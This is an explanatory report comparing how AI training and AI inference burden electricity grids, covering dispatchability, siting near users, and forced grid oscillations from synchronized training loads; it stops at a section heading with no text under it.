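# Is AI inference or AI training harder on the power grid, and what did image and video generators change?

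## Training, inference and what makes a load hard for a grid

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies use electricity to train models and then to run them for users, a step called inference. A customer can be difficult for a power grid for quite different reasons, some of which play out over seconds and others over a decade. People often claim, without defining "harder," that inference is harder on grids than training because it has to follow users' demand from moment to moment, and that the difficulty has grown since the public gained tools that generate images and video.

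### How the two kinds of work use the chips

Training is the computation that produces or improves a model. The developer passes a very large amount of text, images or other data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers a little after each portion. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, puts the work for a recent leading language model at around 100 septillion calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). No single chip could finish that in a useful time, so developers spread it over up to hundreds of thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

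These accelerators must work in step, each processing its share of the data and then exchanging results with the others before the next round begins. A chip draws more power while calculating than while communicating, and thousands of chips switch between the two at about the same time, so the whole site's demand rises and falls with them. Demand also changes across the site when a job starts, a fault occurs or the system saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state from which work can resume. Apart from such interruptions, *Electricity Demand and Grid Impacts of AI Data Centers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run as a load that stays near its maximum for days or weeks.

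Training, however, includes more than the final run. Epoch AI estimates that final runs made up less than a quarter of spending on research and development computing at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, with the rest going to experiments, failed attempts and models that the companies never released. Training also includes fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a narrower task. Chen and colleagues describe its load as intermittent bursts around a lower average. The description of training as one vast job in lockstep probably fits the largest runs better than it fits much of the other development work.

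An inference request needs far less computation than a training run. The operator keeps a finished model loaded on a group of accelerators, which run it whenever a request arrives and send back the output. Ostrovsky puts an ordinary chatbot answer at roughly 100 trillion calculations, about a trillionth of the training run above, though a request for video takes much more. Chips answering different users don't need to be synchronized with each other. The serving load is the electrical demand of computers answering live requests, and it rises and falls with users' waking hours. Some inference, such as transcribing a video archive, has no user waiting for the result. These jobs can be queued, as can much training, and both count as batch work.

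Chen and colleagues call the load from inference bursty and unpredictable, with a daily cycle on top, while Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026), in *From Barrier to Bridge*, call demand at inference sites smooth. They probably disagree partly because they are describing different scales. The load curves that Chen and colleagues reproduce come from experiments with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in which the power use of a few chips jumps with each piece of work. Bashir and colleagues are describing a site with so many users that their separate bursts average out. A grid operator sees the load of the whole site, which favours the second description, but Bashir and colleagues give no measured load curve from a working inference site.

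### Power, energy and the size of the load

Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity at a given moment, in watts (W). Energy is the amount it uses over a period, in watt-hours (Wh). For example, a flow of 100 megawatts (MW, or million watts) for one hour delivers 100 megawatt-hours. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) gives this example. It comes from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the region's high-voltage grids.

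Confusing energy with power leads to bad comparisons. Estimates collected by Chen and colleagues put the training of OpenAI's GPT-3 at 1.29 gigawatt-hours (GWh) over about 14.8 days on 10,000 GPUs. The average was therefore 3.6 MW, an unremarkable load for a grid. Outside analysts estimate that GPT-4 took more than 50 GWh, some 40 times as much energy, but the demand on the grid depends on how long the job lasted. Using 50 GWh over 100 days would require a steady 21 MW. Using it in 25 days would require 83 MW, and the site would need four times the generating and line capacity.

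In its April 2026 report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) put the 2025 electricity consumption of all the world's data centres at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or trillion watt-hours). Divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, that is an average of about 55 gigawatts (GW, or billion watts). The agency projects about 950 TWh for 2030, an average of roughly 108 GW and around 3% of world electricity demand.

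AI accounts for much of the increase. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, consumption grew by 50% at AI-focused data centres and by 17% at all data centres in 2025, while world electricity demand grew by 3%. The agency expects consumption at AI-focused sites to triple by 2030. It thinks a much faster rise is unlikely before then because of shortages of chips, turbines and grid connections, but more possible afterwards.

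These totals include web hosting, storage and other ordinary computing, and analysts have to estimate how much of the AI-focused part is training and how much is inference. The totals are also annual sums, whereas a grid has to meet demand at every moment of the year.

### How a grid keeps supply equal to demand

Power lines store almost no electricity, so generators must produce what customers are using, plus losses, at each instant. The frequency of the current shows whether supply matches demand. Large generators across a connected grid turn in step, at a speed corresponding to 60 cycles a second in North America. They speed up when supply exceeds demand and slow down when it falls short, and the frequency rises or falls with their speed. NERC compares balancing the grid to running a water utility whose pumps must keep a tank's level within very tight limits while customers draw from it.

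The grid corrects changes in frequency in stages. Inertia acts first, as heavy rotating machines give up or absorb a little momentum, which slows the change. Primary control follows within seconds. Devices called governors raise a generator's output when the frequency drops and lower it when the frequency rises. Electric motors help slightly because they draw less power when they turn more slowly. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) describes this response as immediate and local. Each device reacts to conditions at its own location, without an order from a control room.

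Primary control stops a slide in frequency but does not return the frequency to its target. Secondary control does that centrally over the next few minutes. Each area of the grid has a balancing authority, which is responsible for matching supply and demand within its boundary. Its computers track the area control error, a figure in megawatts that combines the difference between actual and scheduled flow across the boundary with the area's share of the duty to correct the frequency. The computers or a human dispatcher then direct power plants to produce more or less. EEPower's *Frequency Control in a Power System* lists response times of 15 to 30 seconds for primary control and 200 seconds for secondary control. Tertiary control follows after about 15 minutes, when the operator calls on other plants to restore the reserves used in the earlier stages. Exact times vary from grid to grid.

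Over hours and days, grid operators mostly plan. They decide in advance which plants to start (unit commitment), because many take hours to become ready, and then set the output of the running plants to meet demand at the lowest cost (economic dispatch). They also hold reserves against breakdowns and forecasting errors. Chen and colleagues argue that large, rapid changes in AI load force operators to hold more reserves, which adds to the cost of running the grid.

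Grid operators can only use plants and lines that already exist, and new ones take years to build. Bashir and colleagues put the series of studies and upgrade planning for a new large customer at 3 to 7 years. Chen and colleagues put the planning, permitting and construction of major grid upgrades at 5 to 10 years. A developer can build an AI campus in 2 to 5 years.

### Peaks, ramps and load diversity

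Planners have to size power plants and lines for peak load, the highest demand in a period. In Texas, demand peaked at 85.5 GW and averaged 54.4 GW, according to figures used by Bashir and colleagues, so more than a third of the capacity needed at the peak is spare in an average hour. New customers can use that spare capacity, but if they add to the peak, the grid needs more equipment. Deferrable load, which is demand that its owner can delay or pause without defeating its purpose, is therefore very valuable to a grid operator.

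A ramp is a rise or fall in demand, and its speed matters as much as its size. A load that climbs by 300 MW over three hours adds less than 2 MW a minute, which dispatchers can plan for and follow. If it climbs that much in three seconds, dispatchers have no time to respond, and inertia and governors have to absorb the change.

Grids have long served millions of erratic customers without knowing what any of them is about to do. They can do so because of load diversity, the smoothing that occurs when many demands rise and fall at different times. Engineers express it as a diversity factor:

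diversity factor = sum of each customer's own peak ÷ peak of the group as a whole

For residential feeders, the local lines that supply homes, Bashir and colleagues report factors of 1.4 to 3.0. If a thousand homes each reach 5 kilowatts (kW) at some point in the year, their individual peaks add up to 5 MW, but at a factor of 2 the feeder never carries more than 2.5 MW. Over the reported range, the feeder's actual peak is about 29% to 67% below the sum of the individual peaks. If all the homes peaked at the same time, utilities would have to build for the full sum.

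Loads can rise together and still keep much of their diversity. In a heatwave, homes across a city run their air conditioning, so their demand is correlated and the total goes up. But their demand is not synchronised, because buildings and thermostats differ and the compressors cycle on and off at different moments. As a rough illustration, if 10,000 chips each typically stray by 500 W from their average power and vary independently, the variation of the total grows only with the square root of their number, to about 50 kW, whereas if they vary in unison it grows in proportion to their number, to 5 MW.

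A large training run synchronises its chips by design, so it loses most of this smoothing inside the site. The inference load is closer to the air conditioners. Its users act separately from second to second, so their short-term fluctuations average out, but a daily swing remains because many of them open the same assistant at the start of the working day. Bashir and colleagues expect whole fleets of inference servers to scale up together when that happens.

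### Three meanings of "hard to manage"

A load that swings within seconds can be hard to manage because only automatic equipment can respond in time. Large or repeated swings can disturb the grid's frequency and wear out turbine shafts. The IEA describes repeated swings in AI server load of more than 50% of rated capacity within a second. In May 2026 NERC issued an alert that requires grid companies to take seven actions on computational loads. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) attributes the alert to oscillations and large customer-initiated drops in load, both too quick for operators to counter in real time. A site with poor ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a brief voltage disturbance, may also suddenly switch to its own backup supply. Numerous data centres in Northern Virginia did so on 22 July 2026, taking roughly 3,000 MW off the grid, according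 to Henry, in *Large Load Risk*. None of this evidence is specific to inference, since NERC's alert covers computational loads in general and the IEA attributes the swings to both training and model use.

Even a steady load can also be hard to manage if nobody can delay it when supply is short. In the few hours when a heatwave or the loss of a large plant leaves too little generation, the operator needs somebody to use less. A person who asks a chatbot a question expects an immediate answer, whereas a training run can stop at a checkpoint and resume later. Its owner may not agree to stop it, however. Bashir and colleagues point out that a company racing to release a model stands to lose far more from a delay than grids usually pay customers for cutting their demand.

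The remaining difficulty is that demand is hard to forecast years ahead, when utilities must commit money to plants and lines. Data centres fill up with servers gradually and often ask at first for a bigger connection than they need, so their eventual peak is often uncertain, as the IEA notes. A utility may end up paying for idle equipment if it builds too much, or running short if it builds too little. Bashir and colleagues also warn that the computing a transmission project was meant to supply may have moved elsewhere by the time the project is approved. Even a load that is easy to forecast a day ahead, because it follows the same daily curve all year, may be hard to forecast for 2031.

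These difficulties need not occur together, as older customers show. Aluminium smelters can draw several hundred megawatts, but they draw it steadily, and utilities have long written emergency shut-down clauses into their contracts. Steel mills are notorious for sudden ramps. A hospital has a small, predictable load that no operator would want to interrupt. Similarly, a serving load could be smooth from second to second yet impossible to postpone on an evening when power runs short.

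## The case that inference is the harder load

The case that inference is the harder load rests mainly on the hours when power runs short. Even if thousands of separate requests average out from second to second, that smoothness doesn't help an operator who needs the site to use less power on a hot evening. The case also rests on location, because companies want serving sites near their users, often in cities whose power networks already carry heavy loads.

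### How a request turns into power

When a person sends a question to a chatbot, the provider's software passes it to an instance, a running copy of the model on its own group of accelerator chips. In a step called prefill, the chips process all the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) in parallel, which keeps their arithmetic units busy. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) puts a chip's power draw during prefill at 80–90% of its rated maximum.

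The model then generates its answer one token at a time, a phase called decode. For each new token, the chips fetch the model's weights from memory again, along with stored intermediate results called the key-value cache. Fetching the data takes longer than the arithmetic, so power drops to 40–60% of the maximum. A chip rated at 1,000 W would draw 800–900 W while processing the prompt and 400–600 W while writing the answer.

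Decode usually lasts much longer than prefill, and *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports that decode dominates a request's energy use, while prefill's share is negligible. However, the split depends on the job. Measurements with *TokenPowerBench* (2025), which logs power separately for the two phases, show that long prompts raise prefill's share.

A chip that served one person at a time would waste most of its capacity, so operators group requests. With continuous batching, an instance works on many requests at once and starts a new one whenever an old one finishes. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) explains that power rises much less than output. If a chip drew 400 W while answering one person and 600 W while answering thirty at the same speed, the power per answer would fall from 400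 W to 20 W.

Grouping makes each answer cheaper, but it does not free the total from the behaviour of users. Wilkins and colleagues recorded the power of an Nvidia H100 chip running a small Llama model, with a new request every four seconds on average. The sharp rises came when requests arrived and the drops when they finished. Power follows the number of requests in progress until the chip is saturated, and a standard result from queueing theory gives that number:

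requests in progress = arrivals per second × average seconds per request

A service that receives 1,000 requests a second and takes ten seconds to answer each has 10,000 in progress at a time. That number doubles if customers send requests twice as often or want answers that take twice as long. The company can choose how many chips to run, but its customers largely determine how many requests arrive and how long each takes.

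Memory limits how many requests an instance can take on. *Analytical Power-Aware Provisioning for Prefill-Decode Disaggregated AI Inference* (Yan, Chao and colleagues, 2026) models systems that run prefill and decode on separate pools of instances, an arrangement now common in large services. Each request reserves cache space in the decode pool before prefill begins. Once that space runs out, new requests queue, and a shortage in either pool holds up the whole service.

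Operators therefore add instances before they run out of room. They set targets for the delay before the first token and for the time between later ones, and they keep spare capacity in order to meet them:

capacity needed = expected requests per second ÷ highest acceptable utilisation

Yan and colleagues cite earlier work that used limits of 0.85 and 0.90. At 0.90, a service expecting 900 requests a second runs enough instances for 1,000. The spare machines add to the load because an idle server still draws about 20–25% of its peak power, according to Sajadi, Za'ter and colleagues (2026) in *Power Grid Infrastructure for AI Data Centers*. They put the current utilisation of inference servers at about 40%, against about 80% for training. That gap is much wider than a 10% or 15% margin would explain, and part of it probably comes from equipment that companies bought for the busiest hours and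 underuse at other times.

### Why a live request cannot wait

A utility can switch off a water heater for an hour because the tank stays hot, or heat the tank early before an expected shortage. An AI company can't shift a live request either way, because it cannot compute an answer before it has the question, and the user will notice a delay almost at once. *From Chips to Grids* (Nowicka, 2026), a study for the European think tank interface, gives a usual response time of less than 200 milliseconds for live queries.

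Power engineers call a plant or a source of demand dispatchable if an operator can tell it when to run. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, an October 2026 University of Alberta review by Mughees, Li and colleagues, argues that training and inference need comparable amounts of power but differ sharply in dispatchability. Over hours, training resembles a large industrial customer. Its quick swings follow the software's schedule, so the company running the site can anticipate them. Inference varies with when requests arrive and how much work each one turns out to need. Mughees and colleagues call it "effectively non-dispatchable" when users are waiting, because the company cannot defer or interrupt individual requests without breaking its promises on speed.

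The claim that inference and training draw comparable power is the weaker part of this argument. Sajadi and colleagues write that inference takes considerably less power than training, and Nowicka gives 4–6 kW for an inference server and 7–8 kW for a training server. But a company can make up the difference with more servers, and a grid operator cares about the size of the connection rather than the power of one machine.

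The sources agree much more closely on scheduling, although they qualify their claims about both training and inference. Sajadi and colleagues say training is not entirely dispatchable, because stopping it instantly loses any unsaved progress. They also limit their claim about inference to requests served synchronously, meaning while the user waits. OpenAI and Google have begun to offer asynchronous inference, which returns the answer later. Nowicka likewise expects more flexibility from agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps over several minutes. Live conversations still can't be deferred, but that isn't true of all inference. How much of the total load could be deferred is a question for the flexibility trials.

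Mughees and colleagues add that the energy a request uses is unknown until generation ends. A language model keeps generating until it produces a token that marks the end of its answer or reaches a limit. If two prompts have the same length, one may produce a sentence and the other several pages. The uncertainty is greater with agents, because each result can trigger further calls to the model and to other software.

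*A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* disputes this. Its experiments show that energy use rises almost linearly with output length, and earlier work had found that software can estimate that length from the prompt. A request's energy use can therefore be estimated in advance, though not exactly.

Uncertainty about the energy used by one request hardly matters to a grid, since independent variations largely cancel across thousands of requests. Averaging fails when something changes all the requests together. Yan and colleagues point to two such changes: reasoning models, which generate more tokens before they answer, and agents, which turn one task into many model calls. If a provider made either the default for all its users, the average energy per request would rise, and the increase would not cancel out across requests. Unknown energy use is therefore a weak argument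 that inference makes the grid harder to balance on a given evening, but a stronger argument that it makes demand harder to forecast.

### Siting near users

Nowicka argues that inference is drawn towards population centres because a request has to travel to the data centre and back within the time a user will tolerate. Grid connections there are harder to get, and power often costs more. In Europe's main data centre markets, Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, the average wait for a new facility to be connected is 7 to 10 years, and it can reach 13 in the most congested places. A training cluster has no users waiting for a response, so its owner can look for cheap power, as the French company Mistral did when it chose Sweden for a €1.2 billion investment.

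Bashir and colleagues report that serving sites are typically 10–30 MW each, and that many are in metropolitan areas and connect to the local distribution network rather than to high-voltage transmission lines. To a utility, they look like commercial or light industrial customers. Each is small compared with a training campus, but it competes with nearby homes and offices for the same substations and cables.

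Network delay supports this argument less than it seems to. Light travels roughly 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a data centre 1,000 km away adds about 10 milliseconds for the round trip, a twentieth of Nowicka's 200 milliseconds. Real routes are longer and network equipment adds further delay, but someone who spends ten seconds reading an answer as it appears is unlikely to notice. Being close matters much more for voice conversations or for controlling a machine.

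*Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, IEA, 2026) examined 21 large AI data centres in the United States, of 600 MW to 5 GW each, designed to train and run models. Nineteen were within 65 km of the centre of a city with at least 100,000 people. Companies could train models where the grid has spare capacity, but they often build for training near cities too. Building near users does strain some city networks, but location distinguishes inference from training less clearly than the fact that inference can't be delayed.

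### Two sites on a hot evening

Two hypothetical sites illustrate how much that inability could affect the grid. Each is drawing the full 100 MW its connection allows at seven on a hot evening. One serves users, and the other trains a model under a contract that lets the grid operator order a pause. When ordered to pause, the training site saves a checkpoint and drops to 25 MW, the top of the 20–25% idle range that Mughees and colleagues give.

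The example adds a 15% reserve to cover breakdowns, close to the 13.8% reference margin for Texas. For the annual totals, the serving site averages 75% of its peak, the low end of the 75–90% that Spencer and Singh report for data centres. The training site runs at full power except for 50 hours of pauses. The last column shows the same training site if it is not allowed to pause.

| | Serving users | Training, with permission to pause | Training, without permission |
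|---|---|---|---|
| Demand during the shortage | 100 MW | 25 MW | 100 MW |
| Generating capacity to hold, with 15% reserve | 115 MW | 29 MW | 115 MW |
| Energy used in a year | 657 GWh | 872 GWh | 876 GWh |

The training site that can pause uses about a third more energy over the year than the serving site, but the grid has to reserve only a quarter as much generating capacity for it. The best argument for calling inference the harder load is therefore based on the capacity it requires rather than the energy it uses.

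The example favors the argument by assuming that the serving site's demand stays high into the evening. If its customers mostly use it at work, demand might fall to 70 MW by seven in the evening. The grid would then need 81 MW of capacity for it, still almost three times the figure for the training site that pauses. Pausing also reduces the need for power plants more than for power lines, since the line to the training site has to carry 100 MW for the rest of the year.

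More importantly, training is easier on the grid only if its contract allows it to be paused. Otherwise, the training site needs as much capacity as the serving site, and more on an evening when the serving load has already fallen. Mughees and colleagues describe a new type of connection in which a data centre gives up guaranteed supply and lets the grid operator cut its load under stress, often getting connected sooner in return. They add that the cuts must be automatic, verifiable and fast enough to help.

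But companies seem reluctant to use training in this way. Nowicka finds that most AI operators, including those able to shift training, prefer on-site generators and batteries to interrupting the work. Serving sites can install them too, which would narrow the gap between training and inference. She also notes that most clusters run both on the same chips, where the inference part has to stay available. The contrast in the table applies to dedicated sites, and simulations of mixed workloads are a better guide to shared ones.

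### A load that never stops, or one that follows the day

People who call inference the harder load tend to give one of two reasons. Some say its demand is constant, so the grid has to supply it even on windless nights. Others say it follows people's daily habits and rises when other demand does. A real site can have both a high minimum load and a daily rise and fall above it, but these cause different problems, and the arguments based on them face different objections.

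Part of the objection to a flat load is that it is hard to supply with clean power. *Large computational load growth* (Cowie-Haskell, 2025), a master's project at Duke University, simulated new data centre demand on California's grid. It found that to serve 3.5 GW of constant demand without extra gas generation, the state would need to more than double its nuclear capacity, and even that would avoid only about 86% of the added emissions.

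On price, however, constancy can be an advantage. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* draws a comparison with airlines, which can lower the average fare on a route where they reliably fill the seats. Power plants and networks are also expensive to build and cheap to leave running. Recovering their capital cost takes around 40–60% of what an electricity system spends, according to Spencer and Singh, so the price of a unit depends heavily on how many units share that cost. They measure this with the load factor:

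load factor = average demand ÷ peak demand

Texas has a load factor of about 64%. Adding 5 GW of perfectly flat demand would raise it to 66%. If new equipment cost as much per gigawatt as existing equipment, the capital cost per unit of electricity would fall by about 3%, and the total cost per unit by perhaps 1.5%. In Cowie-Haskell's simulation, which added demand in California without adding power plants, savings were only $0.10–0.13 per megawatt-hour at low to moderate demand growth.

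These savings depend on spare capacity. Where supply is tight, the IEA expects new demand to force investment that may raise prices. It considers data centres especially likely to do this because they are large, concentrated and quick to build. In PJM, the grid region that includes Northern Virginia, the price of future generating capacity reached its regulatory cap in successive auctions. The region's market monitor named projected data centre demand as a key cause, though delays to new power plants and changes to the auction rules also contributed.

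The price argument also doesn't help the grid operator meet demand on a hot evening. Spencer and Singh point out that a data centre with a high load factor may still add a great deal to the peak. The IEA's point does weaken the claim that inference is harder on the grid because it never stops, since a long training run is usually even steadier over a day. The stronger objection to a serving site is that nobody can interrupt it, which can be true whatever the shape of its load.

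The version of the argument about daily habits does describe something specific to inference. A load that rises when people are awake needs power plants and lines that are underused at night, so it loses some of the savings a flat load can bring. Cowie-Haskell expects computing for personal use to behave much like household demand, and concludes that it is likely to have worse environmental results than a flat load, though he is cautious about the size of the effect. In California, the results are probably worse because household demand peaks in the evening, as solar output disappears.

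Bashir and colleagues suggest that inference could cause less trouble for the grid if companies spread it over many independent sites, with different kinds of users in different time zones. The fluctuations in demand would partly cancel, restoring some of the grid's old load diversity. Centralised inference would be as concentrated as a training campus. They present the size of the benefit from spreading inference out as a research question and give no measured diversity factor for inference sites.

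Serving users in several time zones could reduce the daily swing in a site's load. Suppose demand from each region varies smoothly over the day, from 30% above its average to 30% below. If a site serves two equally large regions whose peaks are eight hours apart, its load varies by only 15% above and below average. With three such regions, spaced evenly around the clock, the daily swing disappears.

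But a site gets that smoothing only if it serves people who are far away. If inference must run close to its users, every site in a city follows the same local day, and low demand on another continent does not relieve the local substation. If distance matters little, companies can mix users from several time zones and can also build away from crowded networks. The arguments from siting and daily habits are therefore both strongest for services that must run near their users, and weaker for the rest.

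Bashir and colleagues think the most delay-sensitive inference will most likely run near users and the heavier computing in regional hubs. City grids would then carry the load that rises and falls with the local time of day and cannot be delayed, while demand from different time zones would even out mostly at the hubs.

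## The case that training is the harder load

A training site that agrees to pause may be easier to serve than inference on a hot evening, but training can still be harder on the grid's stability from second to second. A large training job can raise and lower its power too quickly for dispatchers to follow, and regularly enough to make distant generators oscillate.

### Why thousands of chips rise and fall together

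*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) explains the cycle using power readings from a large job on NVIDIA's H100 chips. The researchers worked at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, so they had data that outside researchers rarely see.

Training runs in short iterations, each using a small batch of the data. Each chip runs its share of the batch through the model to produce predictions, then works backwards from the errors to calculate gradients, which indicate how the model's internal numbers should change. Both steps require heavy arithmetic, so the chip draws close to its maximum rated power. The chips then exchange and average their gradients so that every copy of the model makes the same update. Power falls close to the idle level during the exchange, and no chip can begin the next iteration until the slowest has finished.

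Developers can overlap some of the exchange with further calculation, but most large jobs still have a substantial wait at the end of each iteration. Saving a checkpoint causes a rarer, longer drop in power, because the chips stop calculating until the save finishes. Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, describes power falling steeply and shooting back up tens of seconds later in *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026).

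Choukse and colleagues report that the drops come about one second to tens of seconds apart, depending on the size of the job. In the trace they published, most of the fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz (Hz), or from one cycle every five seconds to three cycles every second.

They say only that power falls from near maximum to near idle. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop of 80% within milliseconds for an H100. In its example, a job on 50,000 chips draws 35 MW while calculating and 7 MW while communicating. The low periods must be fairly short, however. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) uses measurements in which a server with eight H100s averages 7.3 kW during training and peaks at 8.5 kW. If such a server simply alternated between its peak and 20% of that peak, it could spend only about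 18% of the time at the lower level. This is why training can look flat on an hourly chart even when its power draw swings sharply within each minute.

Suppose a 1 GW site runs a single job and its demand falls to 25% of full power. Before any buffering, the grid loses

1,000 MW − 250 MW = 750 MW

of load, and gets it back when the next iteration starts. This is close to a worst case because it assumes that the cooling and everything else on the site follow the chips. Servers use 60–90% of a data centre's electricity, according to Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*. If only the servers fell to 25%, the swing would be 450–675 MW.

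Power stations cannot follow a change like that. A fast-ramping gas turbine can change its output by 10–20 MW a minute, according to Jensen and colleagues, so one turbine would need at least 37 minutes to make up 750 MW. The site could make the change in roughly 50 milliseconds, the limit that server power supplies impose (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026, *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*).

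Bashir and colleagues argue that a training campus is a new kind of customer because it is as large as an aluminium smelter but switches like a digital circuit. They estimate that its load ramps at tens to hundreds of megawatts per second. Spreading the same chips over hundreds of sites running separate jobs would restore some load diversity.

### How a regular swing can shake a grid

Inertia and governors can usually absorb a single drop in load. Repeated swings can do more harm because a grid has natural frequencies. Generators in different regions behave somewhat like heavy weights joined by springs. After a disturbance, one group speeds up while another slows down, and then they swap, until damping (the loss of energy from the motion) brings them back into step. A load that rises and falls at the same frequency as this motion keeps adding energy to it. Engineers call the result a forced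 oscillation, and it is largest at resonance, when the two frequencies nearly match.

Choukse and colleagues list several ranges of natural frequency in the power system. Regions linked by long lines swing against each other at less than 1 Hz, and neighbouring power plants at about 1–2.5 Hz. The shafts of large turbines twist at about 7 Hz and above, which can fatigue the metal until it breaks. The training trace, at 0.2–3 Hz, overlaps the first two ranges but not the shafts' range. Krajacic and colleagues describe smaller fluctuations of 5–30 Hz within the high-power part of a training cycle, and these do overlap the shafts' range.

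In January 2019, an oscillation of this kind spread across the connected grid after an unstable generating unit in Florida produced a swing of about 200 MW. It continued until operators took the unit out of service. Choukse and colleagues say it caused no serious disruption. Jensen and colleagues, apparently describing the same event, blame an oscillating load and report damage to distant generators. On either account, the disturbance was smaller than the 750 MW swing calculated above.

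A square-shaped swing also contains faster components at multiples of its main frequency. Krajacic and colleagues give the size of each:

A = (4P ÷ hπ) × |sin(hπD)|

Here P is half the full swing, D is the share of each cycle spent at high power, and h is 1 for the main frequency, 2 for twice that frequency, and so on. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates a full swing of 66.7 MW for 100,000 H100s. With D at 0.8, the component at the main frequency is 24.9 MW.

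For the 1 GW site, P is 375 MW and the same D gives about 281 MW. Southern Company, a utility in the south-eastern United States, allows up to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam. Without buffering, the site would reach about 28 times that limit. The load's higher-frequency components can also excite oscillations. In one simulation by Krajacic and colleagues, a load cycling every five seconds excited an oscillation three times as fast.

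Their simulations also show that a grid can pass the usual stability test and still fail. They placed a 150 MW data centre on a small model grid with 1,500 MW of demand, made the centre's power draw swing at one of the grid's natural frequencies, and increased the swing in steps. In the weakest version of the grid, the voltage settled into a steady oscillation when the load moved 70 MW either side of its average. At 80 MW the voltage collapsed, although the standard calculation had rated the grid as stable and well damped. Stronger versions of the grid survived the same swing.

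The size of the power swings the grid could tolerate depended heavily on how closely the frequencies matched. When Krajacic and colleagues cut the generator's damping to a tenth, the weak grid could tolerate swings of only about 41 MW either side of the average. Slowing the swing by 10% raised the limit to 75 MW, and speeding it up by 10% raised it to 136 MW. A developer who changes the batch size, and with it the length of each iteration, could therefore make a harmless job dangerous without using any more power.

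Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, tested a larger system by adding seven 1 GW data centres to a simplified model of the western North American grid. At each site, they made 200 MW of the load fluctuate, with that portion dipping by an average of 30%, 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. The grid's frequency swung by up to 0.2 Hz from peak to trough, which is as wide as the normal US range of 59.9–60.1 Hz given by Jensen and colleagues. The swing exceeded 0.4 Hz when Ko and Zhu halved the generators' inertia. In a model of the north-eastern grid, it was about 0.1 Hz.

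These sizes need caution because the western model already contained unstable oscillations before Ko and Zhu added any fluctuating load, including one at 1.06 Hz, near the middle of the range they chose for training. Operators could not run a real grid for long in that state. The study is better evidence about what makes an oscillation worse. A match in frequency between the load and the grid's unstable motion mattered more than the loss of inertia. When Ko and Zhu replaced seven generators with renewable plants, inertia fell to its lowest level, but the oscillation shrank because the unstable motion near 1 Hz had disappeared.

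Measurements from working grids are much scarcer. Cheerla and Yogarathnam describe a year of recordings by Dominion, the utility that serves much of Northern Virginia. The recordings showed that computers going through their work cycle caused a regular swing at about 0.4 Hz, which engineers had first taken for a grid instability. So training-type swings do reach the grid, though this one turned out not to be a stability problem. Dominion also recorded an oscillation at nearly 15 Hz that lasted about two hours. It came from the input stage of a data centre's backup power units, which an inference site could also have.

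Most other studies rely on artificial load profiles or records of chip activity. Cheerla and Yogarathnam reviewed 160 documents and found no model of a specific data centre that had predicted a measured disturbance it had not been fitted to. The mechanism is well established, but nobody can yet say with much confidence how large a swing a particular grid will tolerate. Regulators are acting despite this uncertainty. According to Mughees and colleagues, NERC's May 2026 alert lists AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to force oscillations.

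### Whether inference does the same

Uptime Institute says that "AI inference does not create similar electrical patterns" to training. A large model may need dozens of chips working in step to answer a request, but groups of chips serving different users do not wait for each other.

If the same 100,000 H100s, each swinging by 667 W, were divided into about 1,390 independent groups of 72, the square-root rule for independent loads puts their combined swing at roughly 1/37 of what it would be if all the chips moved together. It would fall from 66.7 MW to a little under 2 MW. Real groups are not perfectly independent, since a burst of requests affects many of them, but users are very unlikely to reproduce the rhythm of a training job by chance.

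The sources are not unanimous, since the IEA attributes fast swings to model use as well as training. The morning rise in inference, by contrast, follows human schedules, so it should build over minutes and give operators some time to respond. Ko and Zhu's results cannot settle the comparison because their model leaves out inference, which they assumed was small and intermittent. That assumption looks dated for the largest serving sites, but greater size alone would not make their chips work in sync.

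### Cracked turbines and worn-out batteries

Some of the damage may already have happened. In the Bloomberg article *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, Malik (2026) reported on interviews with more than three dozen people in the power and data centre industries, almost all of whom said the physical stress on the facilities was evident.

In the best-known case, a single unnamed person said that gas turbines had developed cracks at Colossus, the AI company xAI's computing site in Memphis, and that the site had batteries to reduce the strain. SpaceX, which owns xAI, did not respond to Bloomberg. Several other unnamed people said that cranks had broken off small gas engines at data centres.

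Andrew Cunningham, chief executive of GeoPura, said on the record that turbines had cracked at much smaller data centres in the United Kingdom. His company supplies hydrogen for fuel cells that smooth power, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. Uptime Institute and others who work with operators told Bloomberg that some batteries installed to absorb the swings had needed replacing within months or even weeks. Amber Villegas-Williamson, a consultant at Uptime, said the problem was appearing around the world.

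These accounts fit the physics but include no inspection reports or failure rates. Malik singles out training as the greatest strain, though neither account of cracked turbines records what the chips were running at the time. The broken machines were supplying data centres directly. A 100 MW swing is a fifth of the output of a 500 MW on-site plant, but only about 0.1% of peak demand in Texas, where hundreds of generators would share the change in load. The reports therefore suggest that AI loads strain the generators that supply them directly, but they are weaker evidence of harm to public grids, unless the swing matches a natural frequency.

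### What it costs to smooth the load

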